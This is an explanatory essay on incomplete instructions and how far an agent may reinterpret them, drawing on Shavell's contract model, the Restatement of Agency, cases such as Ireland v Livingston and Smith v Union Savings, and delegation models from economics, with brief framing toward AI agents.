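# When an agent may reinterpret an underspecified goal: incomplete contracts, from agency law to AI agents

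## What an incomplete instruction is and how an agent can respond

An incomplete contract is an agreement or instruction that does not settle what to do in every situation that may arise. Suppose the owner of a small firm tells her office manager to "replace the office servers" without giving a date, supplier or budget. She expects him to buy this month from the firm's usual supplier, but she doesn't say so because it doesn't occur to her that he might do anything else. A few days later, the manager learns that server prices may soon fall. He could buy now anyway, wait, shop around, or ask her.

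Lawyers and economists have long worked on his problem, and AI researchers have joined them more recently. They call the owner the principal, the person or organisation for whom someone else does a task, and the manager the agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. The agent can also be an AI system, in which case the principal is the operator or user who sets the task. In law, the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from the American Law Institute, a US body that summarises judge-made law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship (one that carries a duty of loyalty) in which both sides agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. The economist Stephen Ross's 1973 definition requires only that one party act for another in some domain of decisions, and his examples include the state and the governed. The office manager meets both definitions.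 An AI system fits Ross's more easily, since the legal one requires the agent to consent.

For "complete" and "incomplete" the most exact definitions come from the legal economist Steven Shavell (2006), in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*. He treats a contract as a list of terms, each of which pairs an event with an act:

K = {(E₁, a₁), …, (Eₘ, aₘ)}

The events must not overlap, but they don't have to cover everything that can happen. In his example, a seller can make something out of material A, B, C or D, and there are two contingencies, a normal one and a problematic one.

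- A contract for A in the normal case and D in the problematic case is fully detailed, with one term per contingency.
- A contract for C whatever happens has less detail but is still "obligationally complete": the seller always has an instruction to follow.
- A contract for B in the normal case, with no provision for the problematic one, has a gap.

The owner's four-word instruction is incomplete in a slightly different way. Like the contract for C, it applies whatever happens, but it names only part of the act and leaves out when, from whom and for how much. Others in the field use the term "incomplete contract" more loosely than Shavell does. In *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the economics, Jean Tirole (1999) found no clear definition, only that one recognises an incomplete contract on seeing it.

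A departure is anything the manager does other than what the owner planned, including holding off when she planned for him to act. A reinterpretation is a departure that he bases on his own reading of her goal, without asking her.

### Gaps, ambiguities and orders that have outlived their purpose

The news about prices reveals a gap in the owner's instruction. She didn't say when to buy, and nothing else she said applies to a falling market. The manager has to interpret her instruction, because even buying this afternoon means choosing a date.

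Ambiguity is a different problem, because the owner did address the matter, but in words that fit two reasonable plans. "Replace" could mean buying the same number of new machines, or retiring the old ones and moving the firm's files to a rented service. Shavell leaves this case out of his model by assuming that the parties describe events and acts clearly.

Now suppose the owner had written "buy from the usual supplier by the 31st", and on the 28th the supplier announces that it will stop repairing what it sells. Her order is clear, but following it may well defeat its purpose. Shavell gives the example of a man renovating his kitchen who specifies an oak floor without qualification. In about three percent of cases he would not want oak, for instance because a shortage delays delivery by six months. He would then prefer maple, and a court could infer this because someone who asks for oak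 probably wants hardwood, not tile. One of Shavell's main results is that courts sometimes serve the parties better by overriding a general term like this one. People write such terms to save effort and don't mean them for every case the words cover.

An explicit order is the hardest of these cases in which to justify a departure, even though the preceding point seems to give agents the same licence. The agent can always simply obey an explicit order, which he can't do when the instructions leave a gap, so he needs a positive argument for departing from it. The order is also the best evidence he has of what the principal wants, and some people really do want oak and will wait six months for it. Shavell proposes letting the parties mark a term "I really mean it", which would oblige the court to enforce it exactly as written. Most everyday instructions have no such mark, so the agent has to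 guess whether the principal was being emphatic or careless.

It also matters who overrides the instruction. In Shavell's model it is a court, which has no stake in the floor and has committed itself to a method that everyone knows in advance. A manager who dislikes the usual supplier's salesman will be unusually easy to persuade that the instruction's purpose justifies overriding it. Shavell warns that his results concern a stylised model and do not support activist courts, and they give even less support to office managers who override their instructions.

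The line between a gap and an explicit order is less clear than this suggests, though, because practically every term covers many contingencies at once, as Shavell points out. Even "oak, unless delivery takes more than six months or the price doubles" leaves out the arrival of an insect pest that eats oak. An agent who wants to escape an order can therefore nearly always describe his situation as one the principal never considered, and sometimes he will be right. The test seems to be how closely the principal's words address what actually happened. If the owner had written "by the 31st, even if prices are about to drop", the manager would have nothing to interpret when he heard the news about prices. Shavell concludes that courts should respect terms this specific, except when a specific term also signals what else the parties want.

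### What the manager can do

He has five options.

- He can follow the presumed plan and buy this month from the usual supplier. This is a guess too, since she never told him the plan, but it is a guess about her intentions and not about what would be best.
- He can act on his own reading of the goal, for example by buying a cheaper make from a new supplier, or by renting capacity and buying nothing.
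- He can wait and see whether prices fall.
- He can ask her.
- He can decline, which means handing the task back and telling her so. That would be odd over a possible discount. It makes more sense if he thinks nobody could do the job properly on the terms she has set.

These options overlap. The owner planned on a purchase this month, so waiting without telling her is as much a reinterpretation as buying from a stranger, even though it feels cautious because he hasn't done anything yet. The old machines might also fail in the meantime, and whether waiting is worth that risk depends on how likely and how large the price drop is. Asking also involves a short wait and takes some of the owner's attention, which she was presumably trying to save by delegating the job, but it leaves the decision with her. If she answers "fine, hold off until the spring" and he agrees, they have renegotiated, meaning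 they have changed the terms by agreement in light of new information.

Unlike the other options, a purchase is also hard to undo. A manager who asks first can still buy the next day, but after a purchase there is very little left to decide.

### Why principals leave things out

Instructions can be incomplete even when management is good. *Incomplete Contracts and Opportunism* (2025) describes a passenger who agrees to pay for a ride to the airport and finds on arrival that the driver can't process the card. Tirole notes that the US State Department works under the objective of "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States", with no list of contingencies.

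The most familiar explanation for incomplete contracts is limited foresight. Tirole says he agreed to give his lecture on incomplete contracts before he had thought through what it would be like. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the AI researcher Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Hadfield, gives the example of a buyer who offers $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The buyer presumably doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither side means the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, but the offer leaves out both conditions even though it looks complete.

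Tirole is nevertheless sceptical that lack of foresight explains as much as economists have claimed. The parties in their models are rational, and rational people can know roughly what is at stake without being able to describe the surprise in advance. He imagines a firm that commissions an invention nobody can describe beforehand. The firm can still sign a contract under which the researcher describes the result afterwards and the firm either buys it at an agreed price or turns it down. As long as the two cannot renegotiate later, this works as well as a full description would have. Similarly, the owner didn't need to foresee a fall in server prices to say "check with me if anything changes". The manager can probably infer very little from her not saying it, since people often leave that instruction out, but the omission does weaken the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the change.

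Drafting also costs time. Shavell puts a fixed cost α on every term, so a contract with two terms costs 2α to write, and a term for one more contingency is worth adding only if

(probability of the contingency) × (what the parties gain by having the right act in it) > α

If being stuck with oak in those three percent of cases would cost the homeowner $2,000 (an invented figure), a clause covering them is worth 0.03 × $2,000 = $60. If writing it would take more than $60 of anyone's time, he is right to leave it out. The clause is worth even less if he expects a sensible builder or court to arrive at maple without being told. Shavell emphasizes that people write less when they expect better interpretation, so part of what looks like carelessness in an instruction is reliance on the person who will read it.

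Other terms fail because nobody could check whether the other side had kept to them. The owner could tell the manager to wait "if you honestly expect a better price", but neither she nor a judge can inspect his expectations. Sometimes what a party needs is hard to describe. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) describes a power plant that needs pure coal from the mine next door but can't specify purity in advance, because coal can contain so many different impurities. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash, and the contract has no term about ash.

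People also leave things out on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe parties who could write a fuller contract today but choose not to, because they expect to know more later and would rather settle the matter then, or have a better-informed adjudicator settle it. The owner may have left out the budget because the quotes weren't in yet. Sometimes one side knows about a missing contingency and keeps quiet because raising it would reveal private information. For example, a supplier who knows that a cheaper model is coming has little desire to discuss what happens if one is released.

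How the agent responds to an omission should depend on which of these reasons explains it. If the owner never thought about prices, she has no view for the manager to discover, so he has to estimate what she would have said. If she was saving effort, she was counting on him to do the usual thing. If she was waiting for the quotes, she meant to decide for herself, and he should ask. But he can't tell which reason applies from her four words, because they are the same in every case.

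### Whether it pays, whether she wants it, whether he may

Suppose the manager departs from the instruction by waiting two months, prices fall, and he buys the same machines for less. Suppose also that the owner's insurer had given her until the end of the month to get rid of the old servers, but she never mentioned it. She did not want him to wait, and would have said so if he had asked. He may well have been entitled to wait anyway, because she set no date and nothing he knew suggested any hurry. In law, an agent's actual authority depends on what he reasonably believes the principal wishes when he acts, given what the principal has conveyed to him, so the undisclosed deadline does not affect the manager's authority.

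So the wait was profitable, unwanted and arguably authorised, and none of these could have been inferred from the other two. Whether it was profitable depends on how things turn out and on what is counted, which here is the price and not the insurance. Whether the owner wanted it depends on everything she cares about, including things the manager has never heard of. Whether he was authorised to wait depends on what the two of them said and did in their dealings with each other.

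An agent can also please the principal without having had authority to act. Open Casebook, an online collection of teaching materials for law students, imagines an administrative assistant who, prompted by a magazine article, picks up a $5 coffee for the boss and has the seller bill the boss for it. The boss may be delighted, but the assistant probably lacked actual authority, because the idea came from the article and not from anything the boss had conveyed. The casebook leaves open whether hiring someone as an assistant might itself convey that authority. It also asks how far an order to fix the brakes extends. The order would cover buying the necessary parts, but not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology, even if the resulting brakes were good.

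Whether an action is "profitable" also depends on whose profit is meant. In Hart's example, high-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. The mine is a trading partner, not an agent in the legal sense, but agents have interests too. Economists use "bias" to mean the difference between the choice an agent prefers and the choice the principal would prefer given the same facts.

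Bias would matter less if the principal could see what the agent sees and does. In *The Economics of Agency*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1984) distinguished two ways in which she can't. With hidden information, the agent knows something relevant that she doesn't, such as the rumour about prices or the quote from another supplier. With hidden action, she can't observe what he does, such as how many suppliers he really called. Neither is the same as incompleteness. Hart notes that even a complete contract, one that provides for everything that can ever happen, may have to deal with both. Incentives sometimes solve the problem completely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the result that if an agent has private knowledge of a project's costs, doesn't mind risk and has enough money, the principal can sell him the whole project for a lump sum and let him keep the returns, which gives him every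 reason to choose well. An office manager can rarely buy the office, so this solution is seldom available to him. When an instruction has a gap, hidden information and hidden action make the agent's choices hard to judge even afterwards. If six weeks go by and no servers arrive, the owner can't tell whether the manager is watching the market or has forgotten, unless he tells her.

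## 1872–2006: How courts treat agents with ambiguous orders

Merchants faced the office manager's problem long before the telephone. A merchant who wanted goods from another continent wrote to an agent there. It could take weeks or months for either to learn that they had understood the letter differently, and by then the agent had often bought something.

In *Ireland v Livingston*, the leading English decision, Joseph Gibbons Livingston had used one such letter to order sugar through agents, George Ireland and others, and then refused what they shipped. The House of Lords settled the dispute in April 1872, after two lower courts had heard it. Later judges cite the case for the rule that if a principal's words are ambiguous and the agent acts in good faith on a reasonable reading of them, the principal can't disown the result by showing that he meant something else.

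An agent's reading of an ambiguous order doesn't have to match what the principal meant. If an order could mean either of two quantities and the agent honestly picks the one the buyer didn't intend, the buyer must accept that quantity, even at a loss. The rule is probably justified because the buyer wrote the order and could easily have made it clearer.

That justification fails when the agent wrote the ambiguous words himself, as in *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 case in the Superior Court of New York City. A London shipowner wanted an oil cargo for the East for his ship, the *Lancing*. His New York brokers cabled him terms of 25 cents a case to Bombay, then "sufficient cargo ballasting" to Calcutta at 21½ cents. The owner took this to mean that only the 25,000 cases the ship needed as ballast would go on to Calcutta at the lower rate. The brokers signed a charter that allowed nearly the reverse,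 and the charterers landed 25,000 cases at Bombay and sent the rest to Calcutta. The owner sued for a little over $2,650.

The owner argued that, since the brokers had written the cable, the 1872 rule should be reversed and the words read in his favour. The judges agreed that the brokers would have been safe if the owner had written the words, but they refused to reverse the rule mechanically and looked at the whole exchange. The brokers had asked for an option and some discretion, the owner hadn't refused, and he had expressly allowed them to combine the two ports. The brokers won, though the court itself called the decision close. The doubt seems justified, because an agent who sends a vague proposal and gets a yes has partly written his own authority, much like an office manager who asks "all right if I sort the servers out?" and gets a nod.

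Even an instruction to ask first can be ambiguous. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Company v. Spicer* (1906), a New York paper maker had appointed a Sydney firm as its agent under a document that required the firm to submit all contracts to New York "for approval". The firm signed a contract to supply a customer, the company didn't perform it, and the customer sued. Chief Justice Griffith thought the document could mean either that the firm could only pass on offers or that it could make provisional contracts that stood unless the company objected. He applied the 1872 rule and added that a customer who had dealt with the agent had an even stronger claim than the agent to rely on a reasonable reading. Justice Isaacs also thought it important that the company could end the arrangement if the agents failed to make sales and deliveries of 10,000 tons a year. Presumably a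 firm that could only forward offers would have had little control over whether it met that target.

The court only upheld an order for a new trial, so it didn't decide what authority the firm had. Still, a principal who uses "submit for approval" to mean "don't sign anything until I reply" might want to write that instead.

### The Colorado loan

The reasoning is easiest to follow in *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (Supreme Court of Colorado, 1935), because the opinion sets out the correspondence and the sums. A Wyoming lender was about to lend $3,000 on a Colorado property. B. T. Smith, who ran the local company that acted as the lender's agent, was to pay off certain taxes and charges on the property out of the loan. The borrower, May Ball, still owed the city $345.84 for paving and $90.86 for a storm sewer, both payable in instalments. Someone had also bought the property's unpaid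 1927 taxes at a tax sale for $114.90, and that claim had to be cleared.

In March 1931 the lender approved the loan on condition that Ball pay about $500 "on City improvement taxes", along with part of her general taxes. Smith wrote back that he would pay the general taxes and the assessments falling due during 1931, which meant the current instalments and not the whole balance. He had already told the lender's Denver agent the same thing, and nobody corrected him. In September the lender sent a cheque for $551.60 and wrote that the money should pay the improvement taxes in full and the delinquent taxes as well. Smith spent $421.72 redeeming the property from the tax sale, which by law also required paying penalties, interest and the following years' taxes. He then paid one instalment on the paving and one on the sewer, bringing the total to $557.96.

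Ball defaulted, the lender foreclosed, and everyone who had signed the note turned out to be insolvent. The lender sued Smith and his company for $427.62 plus interest for misapplying the money. The trial judge directed the jury to find for the lender.

The Supreme Court of Colorado reversed this and ordered judgment for Smith. It held that the lender bore the loss if its instructions reasonably allowed two readings and one of them justified what Smith did. The judges could not reconcile the lender's letters with the figures in the loan application. They also noted that local practice supported Smith, since people in Colorado didn't usually pay off future instalments in advance. No one questioned his honesty and, above all, he had stated his reading in writing and the lender had not corrected it.

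Smith's position is a bit weaker than it looks in the opinion. The paving balance, the sewer balance and the $114.90 add up to exactly $551.60, the amount of the cheque. So the lender very probably did want him to pay both assessments in full, and had overlooked the extra cost of redeeming a property from a tax sale. The judges called it a "violent presumption" that the lender could have expected the cheque to cover everything, but judging by the arithmetic, the lender probably expected something close to that. Smith had all three figures. If he added them up, he knew what the lender meant, and it is hard to see how he could then rely on a different reading.

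If he didn't do it, the decision was sound. He also didn't have enough money to carry out the plan, because redemption plus the full balances would have come to about $858. But the shortfall was a good reason to write one more letter before spending the cheque.

### When the agent can see both meanings

English law doesn't protect everyone who acts on a misreading of unclear words. *Woodhouse AC Israel Cocoa Ltd SA v Nigerian Produce Marketing Co Ltd*, which reached the House of Lords in 1972, concerned promissory estoppel, the doctrine that can hold someone to an assurance about what they will do. Lord Hailsham, the Lord Chancellor, required the assurance to be clear and unequivocal. A far-fetched alternative meaning didn't disqualify it, but if it really was unclear, the other side couldn't enforce it, even if they had relied on their misreading.

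The same vague letter could therefore protect an agent but not a trading partner. This makes sense because a principal who sends an order wants the recipient to act on it, and a recipient who can't ask what it means has to choose a reading. A trading partner who relies on a vague assurance usually hopes to gain a concession from it, and can insist on a clear answer first.

On this reasoning, an agent should have less protection when he notices the ambiguity and can easily reach the principal, because he no longer has to choose a reading to get on with the job. In the Australian case, counsel could argue that nobody buying newsprint in Sydney should have to wait several months to learn whether New York would supply it, but an office manager can't make a similar argument when the owner sits down the corridor.

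An agent who honestly sees only one meaning is in a different position, since he has no reason to ask. An agent who sees more than one should not have to raise every ambiguity, because nearly any instruction has a second meaning if one looks hard enough, and too many questions would defeat the owner's purpose in having him buy the servers for her. Whether he asks should depend on whether the two readings lead to different purchases, how much she would mind the wrong one, and how long an answer would take.

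### What the Restatement asks of the agent

By 2006 the American Law Institute had worked the idea of a reasonable reading into its definition of actual authority, in § 2.01 of the Restatement. An agent whose reasonable belief accords with the principal's "manifestations", the Restatement's word for whatever she has conveyed to him, doesn't need a court to excuse his mistake, because he had authority all along. (Authority can also lapse when circumstances change, which matters most for goals without a deadline.)

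Section 2.02 of the Restatement sets out what an agent may do and how he should interpret his instructions. Open Casebook's *Agency* reprints the section with exercises based on the Restatement's illustrations.

The first clause covers acts that the principal's manifestations designate or imply, and acts "necessary or incidental" to achieving her objectives, as the agent reasonably understands those manifestations and objectives. An agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. An auctioneer hired to sell someone's goods may accept bids. In a harder exercise, relatives authorise the head of their family to settle a lawsuit with a man who cuts timber on their jointly owned land. Open Casebook leaves students to decide whether she may settle by giving him the land. Doing so would serve the objective in the sense that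 it would end the lawsuit, but people who authorise a settlement usually want to keep what the lawsuit is about. It is also hard to call a step "incidental" when it would lose the family more than the dispute itself.

Under the second clause, the principal's meaning governs if the agent knows it. He may rely on what a reasonable person in his position would take her words to mean only if he doesn't know what she meant. That reasonable person must consider the context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's fiduciary duty. This is why it matters whether Smith added up the three figures. An agent who knows what the principal meant can't rely on a different meaning, even if her words could reasonably support it.

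Another exercise shows how the clause can narrow an instruction. Anne manages a photographer's business. He has authorised her to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and from what he told her she believes that she may not bind him in other ways. One publisher's cheque has a term printed on the back that releases all the photographer's claims against the publisher if the cheque is endorsed. The words "endorse and deposit cheques" cover this cheque, but Anne understands that her job is to bank money, and she would find it difficult to argue that she reasonably believed he wanted her to give up his claims.

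The third clause requires the agent's understanding of the principal's objectives to fit what she conveyed and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances in which she gave him the task. So he can't replace the goal he was given with a broader one that would justify more. The owner asked him to replace some servers. She surely also wants the firm to prosper, but he can't treat that as his goal, because it would justify almost anything.

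Section 8.09 limits how the agent can act on his interpretation. He must act only within his actual authority and comply with the principal's lawful instructions about what he does on her behalf. He cannot override a clear and lawful order, however bad he thinks it is, as Shavell's courts may override a general term that works badly. He can argue with her or give up the job. Under § 3.10 his authority ends once the principal has notice that he has renounced it, though he may still have broken a contract if he promised to do the work.

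A purchase can also be valid even though the agent had no right to make it. Under § 2.03, an agent has "apparent authority" if an outsider reasonably believes he is authorised and that belief is traceable to something the principal conveyed. A seller may be able to hold the owner to a purchase on that basis, even though the manager breached § 8.09 by making it. The seller's invoice is therefore weak evidence that the manager was entitled to buy.

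### Why a literal reading is not enough

The owner set no budget. Suppose the manager buys the most expensive servers on the market and correctly points out that nothing in her words forbade it. His argument fails because an agent acts as an extension of the principal, as Deborah DeMott describes the role in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015). DeMott, a Duke University law professor who prepared the 2006 Restatement as its Reporter, contrasts agents with fiduciaries such as trustees, who stand in for someone else and decide what is in that person's best interests. An agent has to interpret instructions faithfully, as he reasonably understands the principal would wish when he decides how to act.

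This rules out the manager's literal reading of the order, because he knows or ought to know that she didn't want the most expensive machines available. It also rules out replacing her judgement with his own, even if he means well. He isn't her trustee, so if she prefers the usual supplier for reasons he finds sentimental, her preference still counts.

An owner's wishes can remove a manager's authority more easily than they can create it. If the manager knows the owner would object to a purchase, he lacks authority to make it even though her words cover it. If he is merely confident that she would be pleased by a purchase her words don't cover, he has no more authority than the assistant who bought the $5 coffee. A sensible agent should therefore be quicker to read an instruction narrowly than broadly. DeMott doesn't put it this way, but this seems to follow from the text she helped to prepare.

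The duty of loyalty also limits self-serving readings. Under § 8.02, an agent may not take a material benefit from an outsider in connection with the principal's transactions. If two suppliers would both fit the order and one offers the manager a free trip, he can't choose that supplier to get the trip and then defend the choice as a reasonable reading of the order.

She could permit it, but DeMott stresses that her consent would have to be specific. It would have to concern this particular act, or a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. He would also have to act in good faith, deal fairly with her and disclose every material fact he knew or should have known. But the consent that lets an agent make ordinary deals can be quite general. It "continues to lurk", in DeMott's phrase, and can hold the principal to a later transaction that she no longer wants.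 "Replace the office servers" is therefore enough to authorize a purchase, but it isn't specific enough to permit the weekend.

This approach depends heavily on the agent's view of what the principal wants, and a biased agent will tend to conclude that the principal wants what he does. The main safeguard in DeMott's account is the principal's continuing right of control, which includes the right to send new instructions at any time. DeMott discusses *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, in which the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by the backers of a California ballot initiative that they could defend it as agents of the state, partly because they would "answer to no one". Control only helps if the principal knows there is something to correct, so it is much less useful when a manager keeps quiet about how he has interpreted his instructions.

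### Emergencies

When an agent faces a problem outside his authority, the doctrine of agency of necessity may extend his powers, but its conditions are strict. According to Legal Guide's *Types of Agency*, an Irish reference page, he must be unable to communicate with the principal, he must act in good faith, and his course of action must be the only reasonable and prudent one. Total strangers to the principal rarely qualify. The typical case involves an existing contract and an urgent threat at sea to a ship, its cargo or someone's life.

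An agent who relies on necessity must have had no reasonable alternative to the course they took. This test is much harder to meet than the one for ambiguous orders, where the agent needs only a reasonable reading and there may be several.

Courts enforced the communication requirement even in the age of sail. In *The Onward* (1873), which Legal Guide cites through a later salvage judgment, lenders held a bottomry bond, a loan secured on a ship and, in this case, its freight and cargo. The court ruled the bond invalid against the cargo because there had been too little communication with the cargo's owners beforehand.

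Phones and email have presumably made the doctrine even harder to invoke. *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* also points out that someone who deals with an agent in an emergency may not know how hard the agent has tried to reach the principal, and can't rely on the agent's own word that he has authority. The doctrine therefore doesn't give people the certainty it was supposed to give them to act at once. The article separately discusses a more limited doctrine under which an agent may recover his expenses, which may matter most to an agent who has spent his own money to save someone's property.

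A possible fall in server prices is far from an emergency. If the old machines failed overnight while the owner was on a long flight, the manager would have a better case for renting temporary capacity. He might not need the doctrine, because keeping the office running until the new servers arrive could well count as incidental to replacing the old ones.

### Approval afterwards

An agent who exceeds his authority may still be protected if the principal ratifies the act, meaning that she accepts it afterwards. She can do this without saying so. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a case from Ceylon, an agent took delivery of part of the goods under a disputed contract and shipped them to his principal in Europe. The principal dealt with the goods and accounted to the seller for them at the contract price. The court held that the principal had ratified the contract.

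A principal's silence can sometimes count as agreement. Chief Justice Griffith, in the High Court of Australia, thought that if the New York company knew of the contract and didn't object within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that it had agreed. This gives an agent a good reason to report promptly, because an owner's month of silence may count in his favour only if she knew what he had bought.

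Ratification is a poor thing to plan on, though. A principal may accept a deal because the goods are already in her warehouse and returning them would cost more than keeping them. Her acceptance doesn't show that the agent was entitled to make the deal when he made it.

### Choosing the supplier

By the same test, choosing a supplier falls within § 2.02(1) because it is a necessary step. The owner told the manager to replace the servers, and he can't do that without buying or renting from someone. It is less clear whether he may choose a supplier other than the usual one.

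That depends first on what he knows. If he knows that by "replace the servers" she means "order from the usual people", perhaps because she said so last time, he has no authority to go elsewhere, even at a lower price. If he doesn't know, he has to ask what a reasonable manager in his place would conclude. Ten years of orders from one firm, with the owner signing off each one, would strongly suggest that she means that firm. If the office has used three suppliers in five years and she has only ever commented on the bill, he can probably choose any reputable seller. A maintenance contract that lapses if he installs another make would count against switching, provided he has notice of it.

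Suppose the agent then honestly and reasonably concludes that he may buy from a new supplier, but his principal wanted the old one. Under the Colorado rule, she bears the loss. She probably wouldn't if the new supplier belonged to his brother-in-law and he hadn't told her, because he owes her a duty of loyalty. And if he had noticed that her instruction could be read either way, thought she might well care, and bought from the new supplier without asking her, he would struggle to defend his reading as reasonable.

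## 1951–2008: How much discretion a principal should give

Courts usually look at an agent's discretion after a purchase has gone wrong, while economists have mostly studied how much discretion the principal should give the agent beforehand. Much of their work goes back to Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), which compares two ways of buying labour. In a sales contract, the two sides agree on the task and the price now. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage now and the employer picks the task later.

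The employer can't pick just anything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, quote Simon's definition of authority: the worker lets the boss select what he does, provided that her choice falls within his "area of acceptance". Counted in money, the payoffs are simple:

employer's payoff = F(x) − w

worker's payoff = w − C(x)

Here x is the task, F(x) is its value to the employer, C(x) is the burden on the worker, and w is the wage, which stays the same whichever task she picks.

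Suppose the office manager could spend next month moving files or clearing a backlog of invoices (all the figures here are invented). Clearing the invoices is worth $7,000 to the owner. Moving the files is worth either $10,000 or $4,000 to her, with equal odds, and she will find out which at the end of this month. Doing either job is as bad for the manager as losing $2,000. If they fix the task today, either one leaves an average of $5,000 for the two of them to share, after subtracting that burden. If she waits and picks the more valuable task, she gets $10,000 half the time and $7,000 the other half, which leaves an average of $6,500 to share, or $1,500 more than if they fix the task today.

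Now suppose he hates invoices so much that doing them is a $6,000 burden to him. When moving the files turns out to be worth only $4,000, she will still put him on invoices, because his wage is already fixed and he bears the burden. The average amount they have to share drops to $4,500, which is less than they would get by agreeing on the files today. With these numbers, employment stops being worthwhile once the burden of the invoices passes $5,000. Beyond that point, they would do better to leave invoices out of his job.

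Letting the employer choose the task later is therefore better than fixing it in advance if she expects to learn something that could change her choice and the worker doesn't much care which task he gets. Her authority should exclude the tasks he would mind most, unless they are worth a great deal to her.

Economists have since questioned whether this explains why firms employ people. Raith (2023) points out in *Employee or Contractor?* that a worker can't sign away his right to choose his own actions, so an employer can't enforce obedience in court. Her only sanction is dismissal, so he obeys only if the wage makes the job worth keeping. Markets can also adapt. An IT specialist, whether employed or independent, will work on the client's database rather than her website if that is what she currently needs, though the contractor can decline or ask for more money. Raith concludes that authority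 has no systematic advantage in adapting to change. That seems right, but it mostly concerns whether to hire an employee or a contractor and doesn't affect the comparison between choosing now and choosing later.

A bigger limitation for the server purchase is that Simon's model assumes the employer is the one who learns something. The owner of the firm won't learn much about servers, but her manager will, so if she keeps the choice for herself, she will make it with less information than he has.

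### An order, a free hand or a cap

The standard model of delegation deals with this case. Suppose the right amount to spend on servers is somewhere between $0 and $100,000, and as far as the owner knows every amount is equally likely. The manager knows the right amount. Call it θ, measured as a fraction of $100,000, so that it runs from 0 to 1. He likes better machines than the firm needs and would always prefer to spend b more than the right amount, so b is his bias. If y is what he actually spends, then

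owner's loss = (y − θ)²

manager's loss = (y − θ − b)²

Squaring makes one big mistake worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. It also makes underspending as bad as overspending, which simplifies the algebra but probably isn't true for servers.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Bengt Holmström with introducing this problem in 1977, in work he published more widely in 1984. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) solved a much more general version. In both versions, the principal can't commit to payments that depend on what the agent does. She can only decide which choices to allow, and the agent then takes the one he likes best.

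If she allows only one amount, it should be $50,000, and her average loss is

∫₀¹ (½ − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

If she lets him spend any amount, he spends θ + b every time and she loses b². With a bias of 0.1, he overspends by $10,000 and her loss is 0.010.

She can also cap his spending at some amount k. He then spends θ + b as long as that is below the cap, which costs her b² each time, and he spends exactly k when the right amount is above k − b. Her average loss is

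L(k) = b²(k − b) + ∫ (k − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from k − b to 1

which works out as

L(k) = b²(k − b) + [(1 − k)³ + b³]/3

The derivative with respect to k is b² − (1 − k)², which is zero at k = 1 − b. The loss at that cap is b² − 4b³/3. With a bias of 0.1, the best cap is $90,000 and the loss is about 0.0087.

The $90,000 cap also has a simpler explanation. The manager reaches it whenever the right amount is above $80,000. If that were all the owner knew, her best guess would be $90,000, halfway between $80,000 and $100,000. Ball and Gao show that in a more general setting with an informed agent, the cap should likewise be the choice the principal likes best, given that the agent has reached it. They also find that the cap falls as the bias grows, so a more biased agent should get less discretion.

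Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that, in this model, the cap at 1 − b is the best rule of any kind until the bias reaches one half. No other scheme does better, including one that sometimes punishes large requests at random. Once the bias passes one half, the owner should order $50,000.

Moving from a fixed order to complete discretion removes 88 percent of the owner's loss, and adding the cap removes only about 13 percent of what remains. When the manager's bias is small, most of the benefit comes from letting the manager choose.

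But the law would judge his choices differently. In the model, he may overspend by $10,000 as long as he stays under the cap, because the owner allowed that amount. Under the Restatement, he has no authority to do so if he knows she wants him to spend less. Economists assume that he will do what he prefers within the limits, and they ask where the limits should be set.

### Taking his advice instead

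The owner could keep the decision and ask the manager what to spend. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this in 1982. The agent sends a message that nobody can check and that has no direct effect on his payoff, which economists call cheap talk. The principal then does whatever seems best to her.

He can't credibly tell her the exact amount. If she believed his figure, he would add $10,000 to it, and since she knows that, she wouldn't believe it. But she can believe a vaguer message. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "less than $30,000" and "more than $30,000". She spends the middle of whichever range he reports, which is $15,000 for the lower and $65,000 for the higher. When the right amount is exactly $30,000, he would like her to spend $40,000, which is $25,000 away from both, so he has no preference between the messages. He prefers the lower message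 when the right amount is below $30,000 and the higher one when it is above, so he reports honestly.

Her loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. That is much lower than her loss from giving a fixed order, but about three times her loss from giving him full discretion.

More conversation barely reduces the owner's loss. Goltsman and colleagues show that if she remains free to do as she likes after hearing him, she loses at least b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.030 here, even with several rounds of talk or a neutral mediator. The cap does much better because she has committed not to act on what she learns from his choice.

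Wouter Dessein turned this comparison into a general result in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A principal does better to hand the decision to a better-informed agent than to ask for his advice, as long as their conflict isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In the server example, the condition is easy to work out. With N messages, the best she can do by listening is a loss of

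1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

If N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², so discretion is better. If N is 1, he has told her nothing and she orders $50,000. Discretion is still better if b² is below 1/12, which means a bias below about 0.29. So in this example, discretion is better than one round of advice whenever the advice contains any information.

| Manager's bias | Fixed order | Free hand | Best cap | Best one-round advice |
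|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

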